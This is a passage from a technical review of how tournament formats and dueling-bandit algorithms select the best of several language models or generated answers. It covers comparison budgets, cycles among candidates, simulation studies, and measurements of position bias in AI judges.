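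Medium transitivity excludes this pattern because if A clearly beats B and B clearly beats C, then A must clearly beat C. Clear losses are therefore no longer rare and hard to find. Saad and colleagues cite a nearly linear bound under weak transitivity, but they count a candidate as near-best if it doesn't lose clearly to the single best one, and this weaker requirement may explain the disagreement.

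Strong transitivity also makes the triangle inequality unnecessary, which the KNOCKOUT proof required. The 2017 paper by Falahatgar and colleagues replaces the bracket with a champion that meets the other candidates one at a time. A challenger takes over only if it wins more than ½ + ε/2 of the votes in a match long enough to tell a margin of ε from a margin of zero. With high probability, the champion never gets worse. The best candidate can lose only to a champion within ε of it, and every later champion is at least as good, so small losses can't add up from match to match.

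For eight candidates with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, their formula gives 1,154 votes per match and about 8,100 in all. The equal-split knockout in the previous section needed 12,900 votes and an extra assumption for a similar guarantee. But the seven matches must run one after another, so a developer who relies on human judges would wait for seven batches of votes instead of the knockout's three. For very large pools, the researchers first discard most candidates by comparing them with one strong candidate, which removes a factor of log n from the total.

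The champion method is no safer than a bracket if preferences form a cycle. In the four-candidate example, whichever of A, B and C enters last wins.

### When a knockout survives cycles

Elimination can still find a Condorcet winner when there are cycles among the other candidates, because only that candidate's own matches can eliminate it. The plan of 1,435 judgements for eight candidates therefore works even without a true order, as long as the best candidate has a margin of at least 0.10 over every other.

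Wang and Ding (2026), in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, extend this to margins that the developer doesn't know. Their stopping rule for a match is much like the one in KNOCKOUT, but with no tolerance and no limit on the number of votes, so a match ends only when one candidate has a clear lead. They describe the bracket as one candidate's path to the final. In a pool of eight, it meets one opponent, then the winner of a block of two, then the winner of a block of four. The larger blocks get a larger share of the allowed error, which keeps the total proportional to n. The expected number of comparisons is at most a constant times

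(n/Δ²) · (ln(1/δ) + ln(1/Δ) + 1),

where Δ is the smallest margin between any two candidates.

This is consistent with the quadratic bound, because the formula grows as pairs get closer to even. In the hidden order above, almost every pair is nearly even, so Δ is close to zero and the expression becomes very large. Even a near tie between two weak candidates can delay the tournament, because their match may take a very long time to end. Wang and Ding avoid this problem with a second version, for developers who know a lower limit on the winner's margins, that caps the length of each match so that near ties among the other candidates no longer cause long delays.

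The remaining danger is that there may be no Condorcet winner. Haddenhorst, Bengs and colleagues warn in *Testification of Condorcet Winners in Dueling Bandits* that an algorithm that assumes one exists may still return a supposed winner, with no sign that the assumption failed. This happens in the knockout of A, B, C and D.

As a remedy, Haddenhorst and colleagues suggest picking a candidate by any efficient method and then testing it against all the others. If A wins the knockout of four without meeting C, the test includes that match, and A fails by losing it. In a pool of eight where every margin is at least 0.10, we calculate that the knockout and seven fresh test matches take a total of about 3,650 judgements at δ = 0.05. Testing all 28 pairs takes about 8,900. They also give an algorithm that combines the search and the test, so it can stop early when it has enough evidence that no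 Condorcet winner exists.

If the test fails, the developer needs another definition of best. One option is the Copeland winner, the candidate that beats the most others. Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues use it in *Copeland Dueling Bandits* because it always exists. However, several candidates can qualify, as A, B and C do in the four-candidate cycle. The Borda winner can break the tie if the three win by different margins.

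### Bringing eliminated candidates back as opponents

In a knockout, a poor candidate may never face the opponent that would reveal its weakness. In the four-candidate example, A does well because B has already eliminated C. If the developer could still compare A with C after C's elimination, they could discover A's weakness. Several algorithms keep eliminated candidates as opponents in this way to find a Condorcet winner when preferences among the other candidates form cycles.

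*Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games* (Maiti, Boczar and colleagues, 2023) presents MidSearch, an algorithm that keeps separate lists of candidates and opponents. To shorten the list of candidates, MidSearch looks for an opponent against which roughly the middle candidate does badly, has every remaining candidate play that opponent, and drops the worse half. The Condorcet winner survives because it beats every opponent. MidSearch shortens the list of opponents in a similar way, keeping the ones that do best against a strong candidate. A version can therefore remain an opponent after MidSearch drops it as a candidate.

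Apart from logarithmic factors, MidSearch uses log(1/δ) · Σ 1/Δᵢ² judgements, where Δᵢ is the winner's margin over rival i. Ren and colleagues obtained the same sum, but MidSearch requires neither strong transitivity nor the triangle inequality. The sum becomes very large if even one rival is nearly tied with the winner.

*Verification Based Solution for Structured MAB Problems* (Karnin, 2016) separates the search for a winner from the verification. The search proposes a winner and, for every other candidate, an opponent that clearly beats it. The verification then checks only those defeats. If every other candidate loses to at least one opponent, none of them can be the Condorcet winner, so the proposed one must be. When δ is very small, most of the judgements go to verification, which needs as few as possible because it checks each candidate against the opponent that beats it by the widest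 margin. The search, however, can require on the order of n² judgements.

Saad and colleagues combine elimination with a search for such opponents. Each round of their algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every remaining candidate an equal share of the round's judgements.
2. Use a quarter of that share to look for the opponent that does best against the candidate. The search includes every candidate from the original pool, even those already out.
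3. Use another quarter to measure the candidate's margin against that opponent.
4. Use the remaining half to estimate a low quantile of the candidate's margins against the others still in, somewhere between the worst eighth and the worst quarter.
5. Add the two figures, but count the margin against the strong opponent as zero if it is positive. Drop the eighth of the candidates with the lowest totals.

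The low quantile protects a winner that is almost tied with one rival. The winner's margin against that rival is close to zero and gives the developer little information, but the quantile leaves out the few worst results and reflects the winner's clearer wins. The quantile also tends to be negative for many of the other candidates. Every win for one candidate is a loss for another, so at least a quarter of those remaining must fail to beat at least a quarter of their opponents. If the estimates are accurate, there are therefore always enough candidates with poor records to fill the bottom eighth.

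Dropping an eighth of the candidates each round is far slower than a knockout, which drops half. With eight candidates, it drops one per round and takes seven rounds.

The algorithm starts with a guess at the total number of judgements needed. It accepts the last remaining candidate only if the scores at the cut-off were clearly negative in every round, or if a direct test shows that the candidate beats all the others. Otherwise it doubles the guess and starts again.

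### The cost of finding and confirming a defeat

To express the cost, sort each losing candidate's defeats from largest to smallest. Let Lᵢ be the size of candidate i's sᵢ-th largest defeat, so that at least sᵢ opponents beat it by Lᵢ or more. Saad and colleagues divide the cost into two parts:

exploration = Σ n/(sᵢLᵢ²) + log(1/δ) · max n/(sᵢLᵢ²)

certification = log(1/δ) · Σ 1/Lᵢ²

The sums and the maximum cover every candidate except the winner. Exploration is the number of judgements needed to find an opponent that clearly beats candidate i, and certification is the number then needed to confirm the defeat. If sᵢ of the n candidates clearly beat i, a random search tries about n/sᵢ candidates before it finds one, and each trial takes about 1/Lᵢ² judgements. Looking for the strongest opponent reduces certification but increases exploration. The algorithm finds the best compromise without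 knowing the margins, and its total is never much more than that of MidSearch.

A pool of eight models shows how much this can matter. Suppose the winner beats each of the other seven in 52% of judgements. Those seven form a ring in which each beats the next three in 80% of judgements and loses to the other three by the same margin. With these margins and δ = 0.05, the formulas give the totals below.

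| Procedure | What it must establish | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| MidSearch (Maiti and colleagues) | the winner's narrow lead over each rival | about 52,000 |
| Search and verification (Karnin) | one clear defeat for each rival, after a costly search | about 18,000 |
| Elimination with recalled opponents (Saad and colleagues) | one clear defeat for each rival | about 500 |

The formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so these aren't realistic sample sizes. With eight candidates, the algorithm of Saad and colleagues can't run on fewer than about 1,000 judgements. Still, a gap this large suggests that clear defeats among the losers can be far more informative than the winner's matches.

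In simulations with 64 candidates, the new algorithm needed fewer judgements than MidSearch as the margins among the losers varied from 0.20 to 0.45. Karnin's method became competitive when those margins were large, but the number of judgements it needed grew much faster in pools of 100 to 900 candidates. The researchers rescaled each method once to offset the cautious constants in its proof, so the simulations are a better guide to how the number of judgements grows than to the absolute numbers.

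Part of Karnin's advantage for very small δ comes from bounding the average number of judgements. A reviewer for NIPS (2016), which published the paper, objected that earlier methods had a stronger guarantee, a limit that holds with high probability. Saad and colleagues later proved that the number needed to cover unlucky runs can exceed the average by a factor as large as n. They also showed that, apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can avoid the judgements needed for exploration and certification if it doesn't know where the clear defeats are.

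Recalling eliminated candidates therefore helps elimination find the winner despite cycles, but mainly when the winner beats the other candidates by small margins. When those margins are clear, an ordinary knockout already finds the winner despite cycles.

The large saving in the example also depends on knowing that a Condorcet winner exists. If the leading candidate won only 49% of judgements against one rival instead of 52%, there would be no Condorcet winner. The other seven would still have all their clear defeats, so the algorithm could select the same candidate. Only direct matches between that candidate and the rival can show the difference. Haddenhorst and colleagues prove that an algorithm which must also detect a missing Condorcet winner needs a number of judgements at least proportional to Σ 1/Δᵢ², which is the number MidSearch needs, apart from logarithmic factors.

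A developer may not need to distinguish 49% from 52%. In a pool of eight, checking that the selected candidate doesn't lose to any rival by more than 0.10 takes about 6,900 further judgements. We would include this check, because we might miss a serious defeat if we relied on the assumption alone.

### Close pairs that judges get wrong every time

The results so far assume that more votes eventually reveal which candidate judges favour, and that this is the candidate the developer wants. *Maximum Selection and Sorting with Adversarial Comparators* (Acharya, Falahatgar and colleagues, 2018) does not assume this for close pairs. Each candidate has a true quality, and a comparison is always right if two qualities differ by more than a fixed threshold. Otherwise, an adversary chooses the result. In safety comparisons, the threshold would be the smallest difference in safety that judges reliably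 notice. Below it, judges might always prefer the more polished response, even when it came from the less safe model, and repeating the comparison would not correct the error.

Cycles can then appear even though the candidates have a true order. For example, suppose three candidates have qualities 0, 1 and 2, and the threshold is 1. The adversary can let 0 beat 1 and 1 beat 2, but 2 must beat 0 because their qualities differ by more than the threshold. Each candidate has one win and one loss, so no procedure can tell them apart, and if their labels are random, any procedure picks the worst a third of the time. Therefore, no method can guarantee a candidate less than two thresholds below the best.

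A round robin always achieves this limit if the developer picks the candidate with the most wins. If a candidate y is more than two thresholds worse than the best, any candidate that y beats is at most one threshold better than y, and so more than one threshold worse than the best. The best candidate beats all of those and y, so it has more wins than y, and y can't finish first.

In a knockout, the quality of the best remaining candidate can fall by up to one threshold per round. A pool of eight plays three rounds, so the winner may be three thresholds below the best, compared with two for the round robin. With 1,024 candidates, the bound is ten thresholds. The exact guarantee for a plain knockout is unknown, but simulations by Acharya and colleagues suggest that in large pools of any size, the winner is sometimes more than three thresholds below the best.

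They fix the knockout by saving a random sample of the remaining candidates before each round. At the end, the saved candidates and the last survivors play a round robin. If many candidates are close to the best, the sample probably includes one of them. If only a few are close, the best is unlikely to meet one that can eliminate it. With high probability, the final choice is within three thresholds of the best, and for large pools the number of comparisons is slightly above n.

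A more elaborate method reaches two thresholds with a number of comparisons still proportional to n. It repeatedly compares all remaining candidates with one chosen at random and keeps those that beat it. When that removes too few, it runs many knockout rounds on the same group and keeps the candidates that win most often.

Neither method helps with eight candidates. The proven limit for the more elaborate one is 177 comparisons per candidate, multiplied by a logarithm of the error probability, while a round robin of eight needs only 28 comparisons in total. At an error probability of 5%, the repaired knockout switches to a round robin once 180 or fewer candidates remain, so it would run a pool of eight entirely as a round robin.

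## Simulations and trials of whole tournaments

The theorems give the number of judgements needed for near-certain success in the worst case. A developer with only a few hundred judgements needs to know how often each format picks the best candidate with that many. Researchers have estimated this by simulating sports tournaments, and some have run tournaments with AI judges. Their results depend a lot on whether the formats get the same number of judgements, so a small calculation makes them easier to interpret.

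### One budget spent two ways

Suppose the best of eight candidates wins each judgement against any other with probability 0.6. The other seven are equally good, and all judgements are independent. We calculated how often each format picks the best candidate, using a normal approximation for the round robin. A coin toss decides tied knockout matches, and the round robin picks the candidate that wins the most judgements overall.

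| Format | Judgements per match | Total judgements | Picks the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 10 | 70 | 39% |
| Round robin | 10 | 280 | 65% |
| Knockout | 40 | 280 | 72% |
| Round robin | 13 | 364 | 73% |

With 10 judgements per match, the round robin does far better than the knockout, but it uses 280 judgements rather than 70. If the knockout also uses 280, with 40 per match, the best candidate wins a match 90% of the time instead of 73%, and wins three in a row 72% of the time instead of 39%. The round robin needs about 364 judgements to reach the same 72%. With 70 judgements spread over all 28 pairs, it would pick the best candidate about 35% of the time, slightly less often than the knockout's 39%.

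The knockout does better with the same number of judgements because candidates aren't judged again once they lose a match. In the round robin, the best candidate plays in 7 of the 28 matches, so it takes part in only 70 of the 280 judgements. In the knockout it takes part in about 108 on average, and in 120 if it reaches the final.

If the round robin counted matches won instead of judgements won, it would pick the best candidate only about half the time, because a 6–4 win would count as much as a 10–0 win. Adding up judgements won is therefore the better way to score a round robin with short matches.

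The knockout's advantage can shrink when the field is uneven. Suppose the best candidate wins 55% of judgements against one close rival and 80% against each of the other six, with all win probabilities following the Bradley–Terry model. With 280 judgements, the knockout picks the best candidate about 73% of the time and the round robin about 71%. Comparisons with the weak candidates now help the round robin, because the best candidate wins them slightly more often than its rival does. All these figures assume independent judgements, and a later section covers correlated errors.

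### Fields of varied ability

In *Three Prominent Tournament Formats*, Ryvkin and Ortmann (2006) simulated tournaments in which every player has a different ability, drawn at random from a distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In each match, a player's performance is their ability plus fresh random noise, and the better performance wins. When the noise also has a standard deviation of 1, a player who is one standard deviation better than an opponent wins about 76% of their matches.

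The researchers measured how often the player with the highest ability won the tournament under three distributions of ability. The normal distribution has a few players well above average, the uniform distribution has a hard upper limit, and the Pareto distribution has a long upper tail, so a few players are far better than the rest. Each cell below gives the knockout's figure and then the round robin's.

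| Players | Matches | Normal | Uniform | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 / 6 | 60% / 60% | 60% / 59% | 51% / 51% |
| 8 | 7 / 28 | 50% / 55% | 45% / 49% | 49% / 56% |
| 16 | 15 / 120 | 42% / 55% | 31% / 40% | 54% / 68% |
| 128 | 127 / 8,128 | 30% / 68% | 8% / 19% | 73% / 85% |

They also simulated a contest, in which each player performs once and the best performance wins. This is like scoring each model once by itself. With eight players of normally distributed ability, the best player won 46% of the time in the contest, 50% in the knockout and 55% in the round robin.

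The round robin's five-point lead came from playing 28 matches, while the knockout played 7. The knockout could use the same number of comparisons if each match averaged four performances by each player, which would halve the noise. By our rough estimate, it would then find the best player about 70% of the time. As in the first calculation, the ranking of the two formats reverses when they use the same number of comparisons.

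Ryvkin and Ortmann let the formats use different numbers of matches and assign a cost to each match. For eight players of normally distributed ability, the round robin is worth its 21 extra matches only if each costs less than about 0.24% of the value of finding the best player. They also penalise the round robin for taking seven rounds instead of three. This penalty doesn't apply to language models, because all their round-robin matches can run in one batch.

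Surprisingly, the best player can be easier to find in a larger field. With uniformly distributed abilities, the knockout's success rate falls from 60% with four players to 8% with 128, because the players crowd together below the upper limit. With the Pareto distribution, however, it dips from 51% to 49% at eight players and then rises to 73%. A larger field offers more chances of an upset, but it also tends to include an exceptional player who is far ahead of the second-best, and in large fields this second effect is stronger.

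With normally distributed abilities, the knockout gets steadily worse as the field grows, while the round robin falls to 55% and then recovers to 68%. Ryvkin and Ortmann explain that the best player can lose a few matches in a round robin and still win, partly because the other strong players also take points from one another. They also found a range in which more noise helped the best player, but only in round robins of more than 64 players, so it has little bearing on a pool of eight.

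A developer who adds more variants of the same recipe probably creates a crowded field, which lowers the chance of picking the best model. The chosen model may still be safer, since the second-best of 16 may be safer than the best of eight. The version of the study published in 2008, *The Predictive Power of Three Prominent Tournament Formats*, therefore adds two measures, the winner's expected ability and expected rank. Both can also rise or fall unexpectedly as the field grows or the noise increases.

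### Ranking the whole field or picking a winner

Sziklai and colleagues compared formats by how well they reproduced the true ranking of 32 players for a given number of matches. They simulated a million tournaments for each of six sets of win probabilities. Three sets came from the ratings of real chess players, football clubs and tennis players. The other three used a formula in which each place of difference in the true ranking adds 1, 5 or 10 percentage points to the stronger player's chance of winning.

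Their main measure was the number of inversions, or pairs in which the weaker player finishes above the stronger one. A five-round Swiss tournament and their version of a knockout both take 80 matches. The Swiss ranking had fewer inversions in 56% of simulations with the chess ratings and in 94% with the steepest formula. It also beat every format that began with a group stage. But the Swiss system and the knockout performed about equally well on the winner's average true rank.

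They also found that repeating matches was inefficient. A knockout in which each pair plays three times takes 240 matches instead of 80, yet it reduced inversions by less than 8%. Running two knockouts with different draws, plus tie-breaks, did better with about 160 matches.

This seems to contradict the theorems, in which a knockout works because each match collects many votes. Much of the conflict comes from measuring the whole ranking. Under the formula that adds 1 point per place, the best player beats a randomly chosen opponent 66% of the time, and would win five such matches in a row about 13% of the time, or about 20% if each match is the best of three. Both figures are slightly too high, because later opponents tend to be stronger, but repeated matches clearly help the best player much more than an 8% drop in inversions suggests. Sziklai and colleagues note that a 1995 study by Appleton,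 which counted how often the best of eight players won, found a large benefit from triple matches. In their own field of 32, the benefit for the winner's average rank was smaller.

The budget also understates the benefit because it includes matches for the lower places, which a developer can skip. These make up 49 of the 80 matches, or 147 of the 240 with triple matches.

The simulations also assume a single true order in which a larger gap always means a higher chance of winning. As under the Bradley–Terry model, results against different opponents help show which of two players is better, which favours new opponents over repeated ones. The advice of Sziklai and colleagues applies more strongly if safety in a given pool is close to a single scale.

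They were surprised at how poorly the round robin picked the winner under the two steeper formulas. With 10 points per place, the best player always beats everyone ranked sixth or lower, and the second-best always beats everyone ranked seventh or lower. We calculate that the best player wins 30.0 of its 31 matches on average and the second-best 29.4. As in the 1994 model, most matches do not help distinguish the top two players.

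Seeding, which keeps the strongest players apart in the early rounds, improved a format by up to 10% when the organiser knew the true ranking. The gain was at most 3% when the advance ratings contained realistic errors. A developer could seed a knockout with scores from an automatic safety test, but it probably wouldn't make much difference.

### Agreement with leaderboards and human grades

Researchers know the candidates' true strengths in a simulation. When they use real models and AI judges, they need another way to tell which candidate is best, and several have used a leaderboard based on human votes.

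*Arena-Lite* (Son, Oh and colleagues) runs a separate, randomly drawn knockout for every prompt, then fits Bradley–Terry strengths to all the results. A model that loses on one prompt plays again on the next, so one wrong verdict can't remove it for good. The method is therefore an efficient way to choose which pairs to compare, but it doesn't test eliminating models in stages.

Their method needed 9,000 comparisons for 19 leading models and 500 prompts. A full round robin would have needed 85,500, and they didn't run one. Instead, they compared their method with the common practice of judging every model against one fixed baseline model, which needs 9,500. They treated the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, as the true ranking. They measured agreement with it using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical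 and about 0 if they are unrelated.

With GPT-4o as the judge and all 500 prompts, the correlation was 0.970 for the knockouts and 0.964 for the baseline method. With 250 prompts, the baseline was slightly higher, at 0.963 to 0.960. The knockouts helped more when the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, where the correlation was 0.811 for the knockouts and 0.756 for the baseline. But with the two smallest judges, the baseline agreed better with the leaderboard.

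Son and colleagues also simulated the two methods with model strengths taken from Chatbot Arena, and the knockouts did better throughout. We give this simulation less weight because its printed formula multiplies the judge's accuracy by the true win probability. If the accuracy is 0.6, two equal models would each win 30% of the time, which leaves 40% of the verdicts unexplained.

A high correlation doesn't show that the top pick is right. Among 19 models, swapping the first and second lowers Spearman's correlation only to 0.998, so a method could score 0.97 and still name the wrong winner every time.

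The same problem affects *DR-Arena* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which ranked six research agents (AI systems that search the web and write reports) in a four-round Swiss tournament. Each match covered the same 30 collections of linked web pages, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions and judged the answers. No two agents met twice, so the tournament included 12 of the 15 possible pairs, only a fifth fewer matches than a round robin.

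The ground truth was the human ranking on Search Arena, a similar site for models that search the web, and Spearman's correlation with it was 0.94. With six competitors, that value means the two rankings differ only by a swap of one pair of neighbours, in this case the fifth and sixth agents. Swapping the first and second would have given the same correlation.

The tournament put the right agent first, but this was a fairly easy test because GPT-5.1-Search led the human ranking by 59 points, which corresponds to winning about 58% of votes against the runner-up. The agents in second to fifth place were within 12 points of one another, so the human ranking gives little basis for choosing among them. Even the best of those four would win only about 52% of votes against the worst.

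In *PSYCHEPASS*, Chen, Wan and colleagues (2026) used a Swiss tournament to compare 12 models as counsellors for simulated clients. Its four rounds covered 24 of the 66 possible pairs. Each match used 100 clients, and DeepSeek-R1 judged each pair of conversations in both orders.

As a check on the format, six of the models went through both a Swiss tournament and a full round robin. Each model had 600 contests in the Swiss tournament and 1,000 in the round robin, and the final ratings did not differ significantly. The round robin was treated as the truth, but it used the same judge, so any consistent error by the judge would appear in both. The close agreement is also not very surprising, because each model met three of its five opponents in the Swiss tournament.

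In the main tournament, GPT-5.2 won 82% of its contests, mostly against other strong models. But under the researchers' own formula, its published rating implies only a 64% chance of beating the model in last place. The fitting procedure may have stopped too early. If so, similar ratings are weaker evidence that the two formats agree.

Their comparison of the AI judge with two experienced human counsellors on 30 cases is more useful for a developer. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When a strong model met a weak one, the judge's kappa with the two counsellors was 1.00 and 0.96. When two strong models met, it was only 0.58 and 0.57, even though the counsellors' kappa with each other was 0.85. The figures are rough because there were so few cases, but they suggest that an AI judge may be least reliable in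 the close late matches that decide the winner.

*Knockout LLM Assessment* measures accuracy against human grades. Llama models judged university exam answers and machine translations. In each match, the judge scored two answers to the same question, and the higher-scoring one advanced. An answer's final grade was the average of all its scores. The correlation between these final grades and the human grades averaged 0.475, compared with 0.405 when the judge scored each answer by itself. For the largest judge on translations, however, the knockout lowered the correlation from 0.397 to 0.268.

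These correlations describe the grades of all the answers, including those that lost in the first round, so they don't show how often the champion was the answer with the highest human grade. The study also has no round robin for comparison, so it provides evidence for judging answers side by side but not for eliminating them in stages.

### Picking a correct answer

Problems with known solutions give the clearest test of a tournament's top pick. A language model writes several answers to one question, a tournament selects one, and researchers check it against an answer key. The candidates in these trials are answers instead of models, and more than one may be correct.

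Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, tested a knockout on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They used two models together to write the answers and compare them. A knockout among 64 answers raised accuracy to about 55%, from 45% for a single answer. With QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, a knockout among 16 answers raised accuracy from 60% to 72%.

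They also ran a round robin on the same sets of answers. It did better than the knockout in some cases and worse in others, and the differences were generally small. Each match had four comparisons in both formats, so with 16 answers the round robin used 480 comparisons and the knockout 60. On these questions, using eight times as many comparisons hardly improved the results. The round robin's accuracy stopped improving once each answer had met four or five opponents, so most of its comparisons were unnecessary.

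One reason may be that some errors don't go away with more comparisons. On a subset of questions where the judging models seemed to prefer correct answers more than half the time, the knockout's accuracy rose from 55% to 80% as the number of answers grew. A model that lacks the knowledge to tell a correct answer from a wrong one will repeat its mistake in both formats. But the formats are vulnerable to different mistakes. The knockout can eliminate a correct answer because the judge always prefers one particular wrong answer to it. In the round robin, that correct answer can still win if it does well against the others, though it can lose to a wrong answer with an unusually high average.

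In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026), a judge model compares the two answers in each match using five prompts, each covering a different aspect, such as logic or factual accuracy. For each aspect, the judge compares the answers in both orders. If its two verdicts disagree, the method picks one of the answers at random for that aspect.

Their most direct comparison of formats used 300 problems about legal chess moves. GPT-5.2 wrote eight answers to each problem, and GPT-5-mini judged them. At least one of the eight answers was correct for 80% of the problems, so no tournament could score higher than 80%.

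| Format | Matches | Correct answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 70.0% |
| Swiss system, three rounds | 12 | 70.3% |
| Double elimination (out after two losses) | 14 or 15 | 72.3% |
| Round robin | 28 | 75.7% |

Guan and Du conclude that the knockout captures most of the available information. This is true of its overall accuracy, but of the 240 problems with at least one correct answer, the knockout chose a wrong answer in 30 and the round robin in 13. For a developer who releases a model after a single tournament, avoiding more than half of these errors could justify the round robin's extra comparisons.

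In a second chess task, the ground truth was a score from the chess engine Stockfish, so moves could be better or worse instead of just right or wrong. The researchers tested only the three formats that need fewer comparisons. The knockout did best with moves from GPT-5.2, and double elimination did best with moves from Gemini 3.1 Pro. This inconsistency suggests that the differences among the three formats are mostly noise.

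### Strong candidates that lose early

Guan and Du examined cases where a tournament of 16 answers missed a correct one and found two recurring causes. Sometimes the judges split narrowly and the majority was wrong. Other times, a correct answer lost to another strong answer in an early round.

They consider the second cause minor, because repeating the tournaments with five random draws changed the results little. On the legal-move problems with GPT-5.2, accuracy ranged only from 68.7% to 71.3%. But each of these figures is an average over 300 tournaments, so good and bad luck in the draw can largely cancel out even if it decides many individual tournaments. The draw can therefore still decide the result for a developer who runs only one knockout.

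The researchers also point out that most problems have several correct answers, so if one is eliminated early, another can still win. There is no such backup when only one candidate is best. In the legal-move problems, the judges preferred a correct answer to a wrong one in 87.9% of matches. At that rate, a single correct answer among eight would win all three of its matches only 68% of the time, assuming the results were independent. Two versions of one model are usually much harder to tell apart than a legal and an illegal chess move.

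The tournament was most likely to miss a correct answer on hard questions. GPT-5.2 wrote 16 answers to each of 300 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many academic fields. At least one answer was correct for only 28% of the questions, and the tournament chose a wrong answer for 45% of those questions. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it missed the correct answer in fewer than 3% of the cases where there was one.

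### Longer matches or more opponents

The legal-move trial happens to match the calculation at the start of this section. The knockout took 70 judge calls per problem (seven matches × five aspects × two orders), and the round robin took 280. The trial therefore covers the first two rows of that table but not the third, a knockout with 280 calls.

Guan and Du also tested longer matches by replacing the five aspects with one general question, which answer is better, and asking it either once or five times per match. Asking five times raised accuracy on the legal-move problems from 59.3% to 61.7%. Across four sets of problems and two answer-writing models, the gain was between 0.7 and 3.2 percentage points. Asking about five different aspects took the same number of calls as asking the general question five times, and gave 70.0% accuracy on the legal-move problems.

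Repeating a question to the same judge therefore helped much less than independent votes would have. On these problems, using four times as many calls to judge new pairings raised accuracy by 5.7 points, while using five times as many to repeat the same question raised it by 2.3 points. The comparison isn't exact, since the round robin used the five aspects and the repeated votes didn't. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a knockout with 280 calls would have beaten the round robin here, although the calculation predicts that it would with independent votes.

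In these trials, all the votes in a match concerned the same two answers, so a judge that misread one of them was likely to misread it again. A developer comparing models can use a new prompt and a new pair of responses for every vote. Longer matches should therefore help more than they did in this trial, although they can't correct a bias that the judge shows on every prompt.

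## Experiments on judges: does display order decide the verdict?

Longer matches help only if the judge tends to favour the better candidate. Display order can prevent that, because some judges lean towards the response shown first, or the one shown second, regardless of content.

Experimenters check whether display order affects the verdict with a swap test, in which they show the judge each pair twice and swap the order of the responses the second time. A judge that ignores order picks the same response both times, so its answer changes from "first" to "second" or vice versa. If its answer stays the same, it has picked a different response and so reversed its verdict. The reversal rate is the share of pairs on which this happens.

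### What a biased judge does to a match

If we model position bias as a number b, the better candidate wins a judgement with probability ½ + Δ + b when it appears first and ½ + Δ − b when it appears second. With Δ = 0.10 and b = 0.15, it wins 75% of the time when it appears first and 45% when it appears second.

If the best candidate appears second in all 40 votes of a match, it wins only about 26% of the time. Its chance falls to 11% with 150 votes and below 1% with 600, because more votes measure the judge's leaning more precisely, and here the judge leans towards the wrong candidate. This happens whenever b is larger than Δ, so the same judge's bias can decide the result when two candidates are close but be harmless when one is clearly better.

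The reversal rate alone isn't enough to determine b. If the two verdicts on a pair are independent draws with these probabilities, they contradict each other 52.5% of the time. Without position bias the figure would still be 48%, because a judge that favours the better candidate only 60% of the time often contradicts itself.

The direction of the reversals is more informative. Half the difference between the share of pairs on which the judge picks the response shown first both times and the share on which it picks the response shown second both times is an estimate of b. In the example, the shares are 41.25% and 11.25%, which recovers b = 0.15. If a judge reverses on 30% of pairs, estimating b to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 115 pairs, each judged twice.

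### Measurements on AI judges in 2026

In October 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*) gave seven language models 439 pairs of answers from a preference-training dataset, each with one preferred and one rejected answer. They sent each prompt again with the order of the answers swapped, and again unchanged. They then subtracted the verdicts that changed on the unchanged repeat from those that changed after the swap.

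| Judge | Changed after swap | Changed on repetition | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4% | 3% | 1 (−1 to 3) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5% | 2% | 3 (1 to 5) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7% | 4% | 3 (1 to 6) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15% | 9% | 6 (2 to 10) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% | 9% | 6 (2 to 9) |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 26% | 5% | 21 (17 to 25) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 4% | 37 (32 to 42) |

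The study counts a judge as position-biased only if the whole interval lies above 5 points, and none of the five 2026 judges meets that definition. Four of the five still show a statistically significant effect, which could be as large as 9 or 10 points for Qwen and Haiku. Even so, the estimated effect is much smaller than in 2024. Allowing for the judges' inconsistency, the point estimates imply a b of at most about 0.04 for the 2026 judges, compared with up to about 0.12 for GPT-4o and 0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

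Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Display order changed between 8% and 24% of their verdicts, beyond the changes expected from repetition alone. All eight met the definition of bias, even though the prompt told every judge to ignore the order. Six of them gave the same verdict more than 99.7% of the time when given a prompt from this set again, so a judge can be almost perfectly repeatable and still biased. Typed decision models are attractive for a large tournament because a typical 2026 language model costs 37 times as much per verdict.

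Other 2026 studies report far more reversals. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, swapped the order of the texts in each pair, averaging about 3,500 tokens for creative writing and 4,800 for clinical reviews. GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent verdicts on 46% of the creative pairs and 56% of the clinical ones. The rates were 79% and 49% for GPT-4o-mini, 62% and 46% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 11% and 23% for Kimi-K2.6, the most consistent judge on creative writing.

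Consistency across display orders didn't make a judge accurate. Kimi-K2.6 agreed with the reference preferences on only 56% of the creative pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Correcting for order won't reveal when a judge prefers the wrong text in both orders.

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, used even more similar pairs. Both versions contained the same answer and an advertisement for the same product, differing only in the advertisement's position and slightly in its wording. Eight judges answered six questions about each pair and could call a tie. On average, 31.4% of their verdicts failed the swap test. The rate ranged from 21% for GPT-5.4 with labelled advertisements to 47% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with unlabelled ones.

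### Why the studies disagree

The studies count different things. Lukassen and colleagues subtract the changes that occur when a comparison is repeated, while the other two report all contradictions. The advertising study also counts a change from a tie to a win as a failure, which gives the judge more ways to fail.

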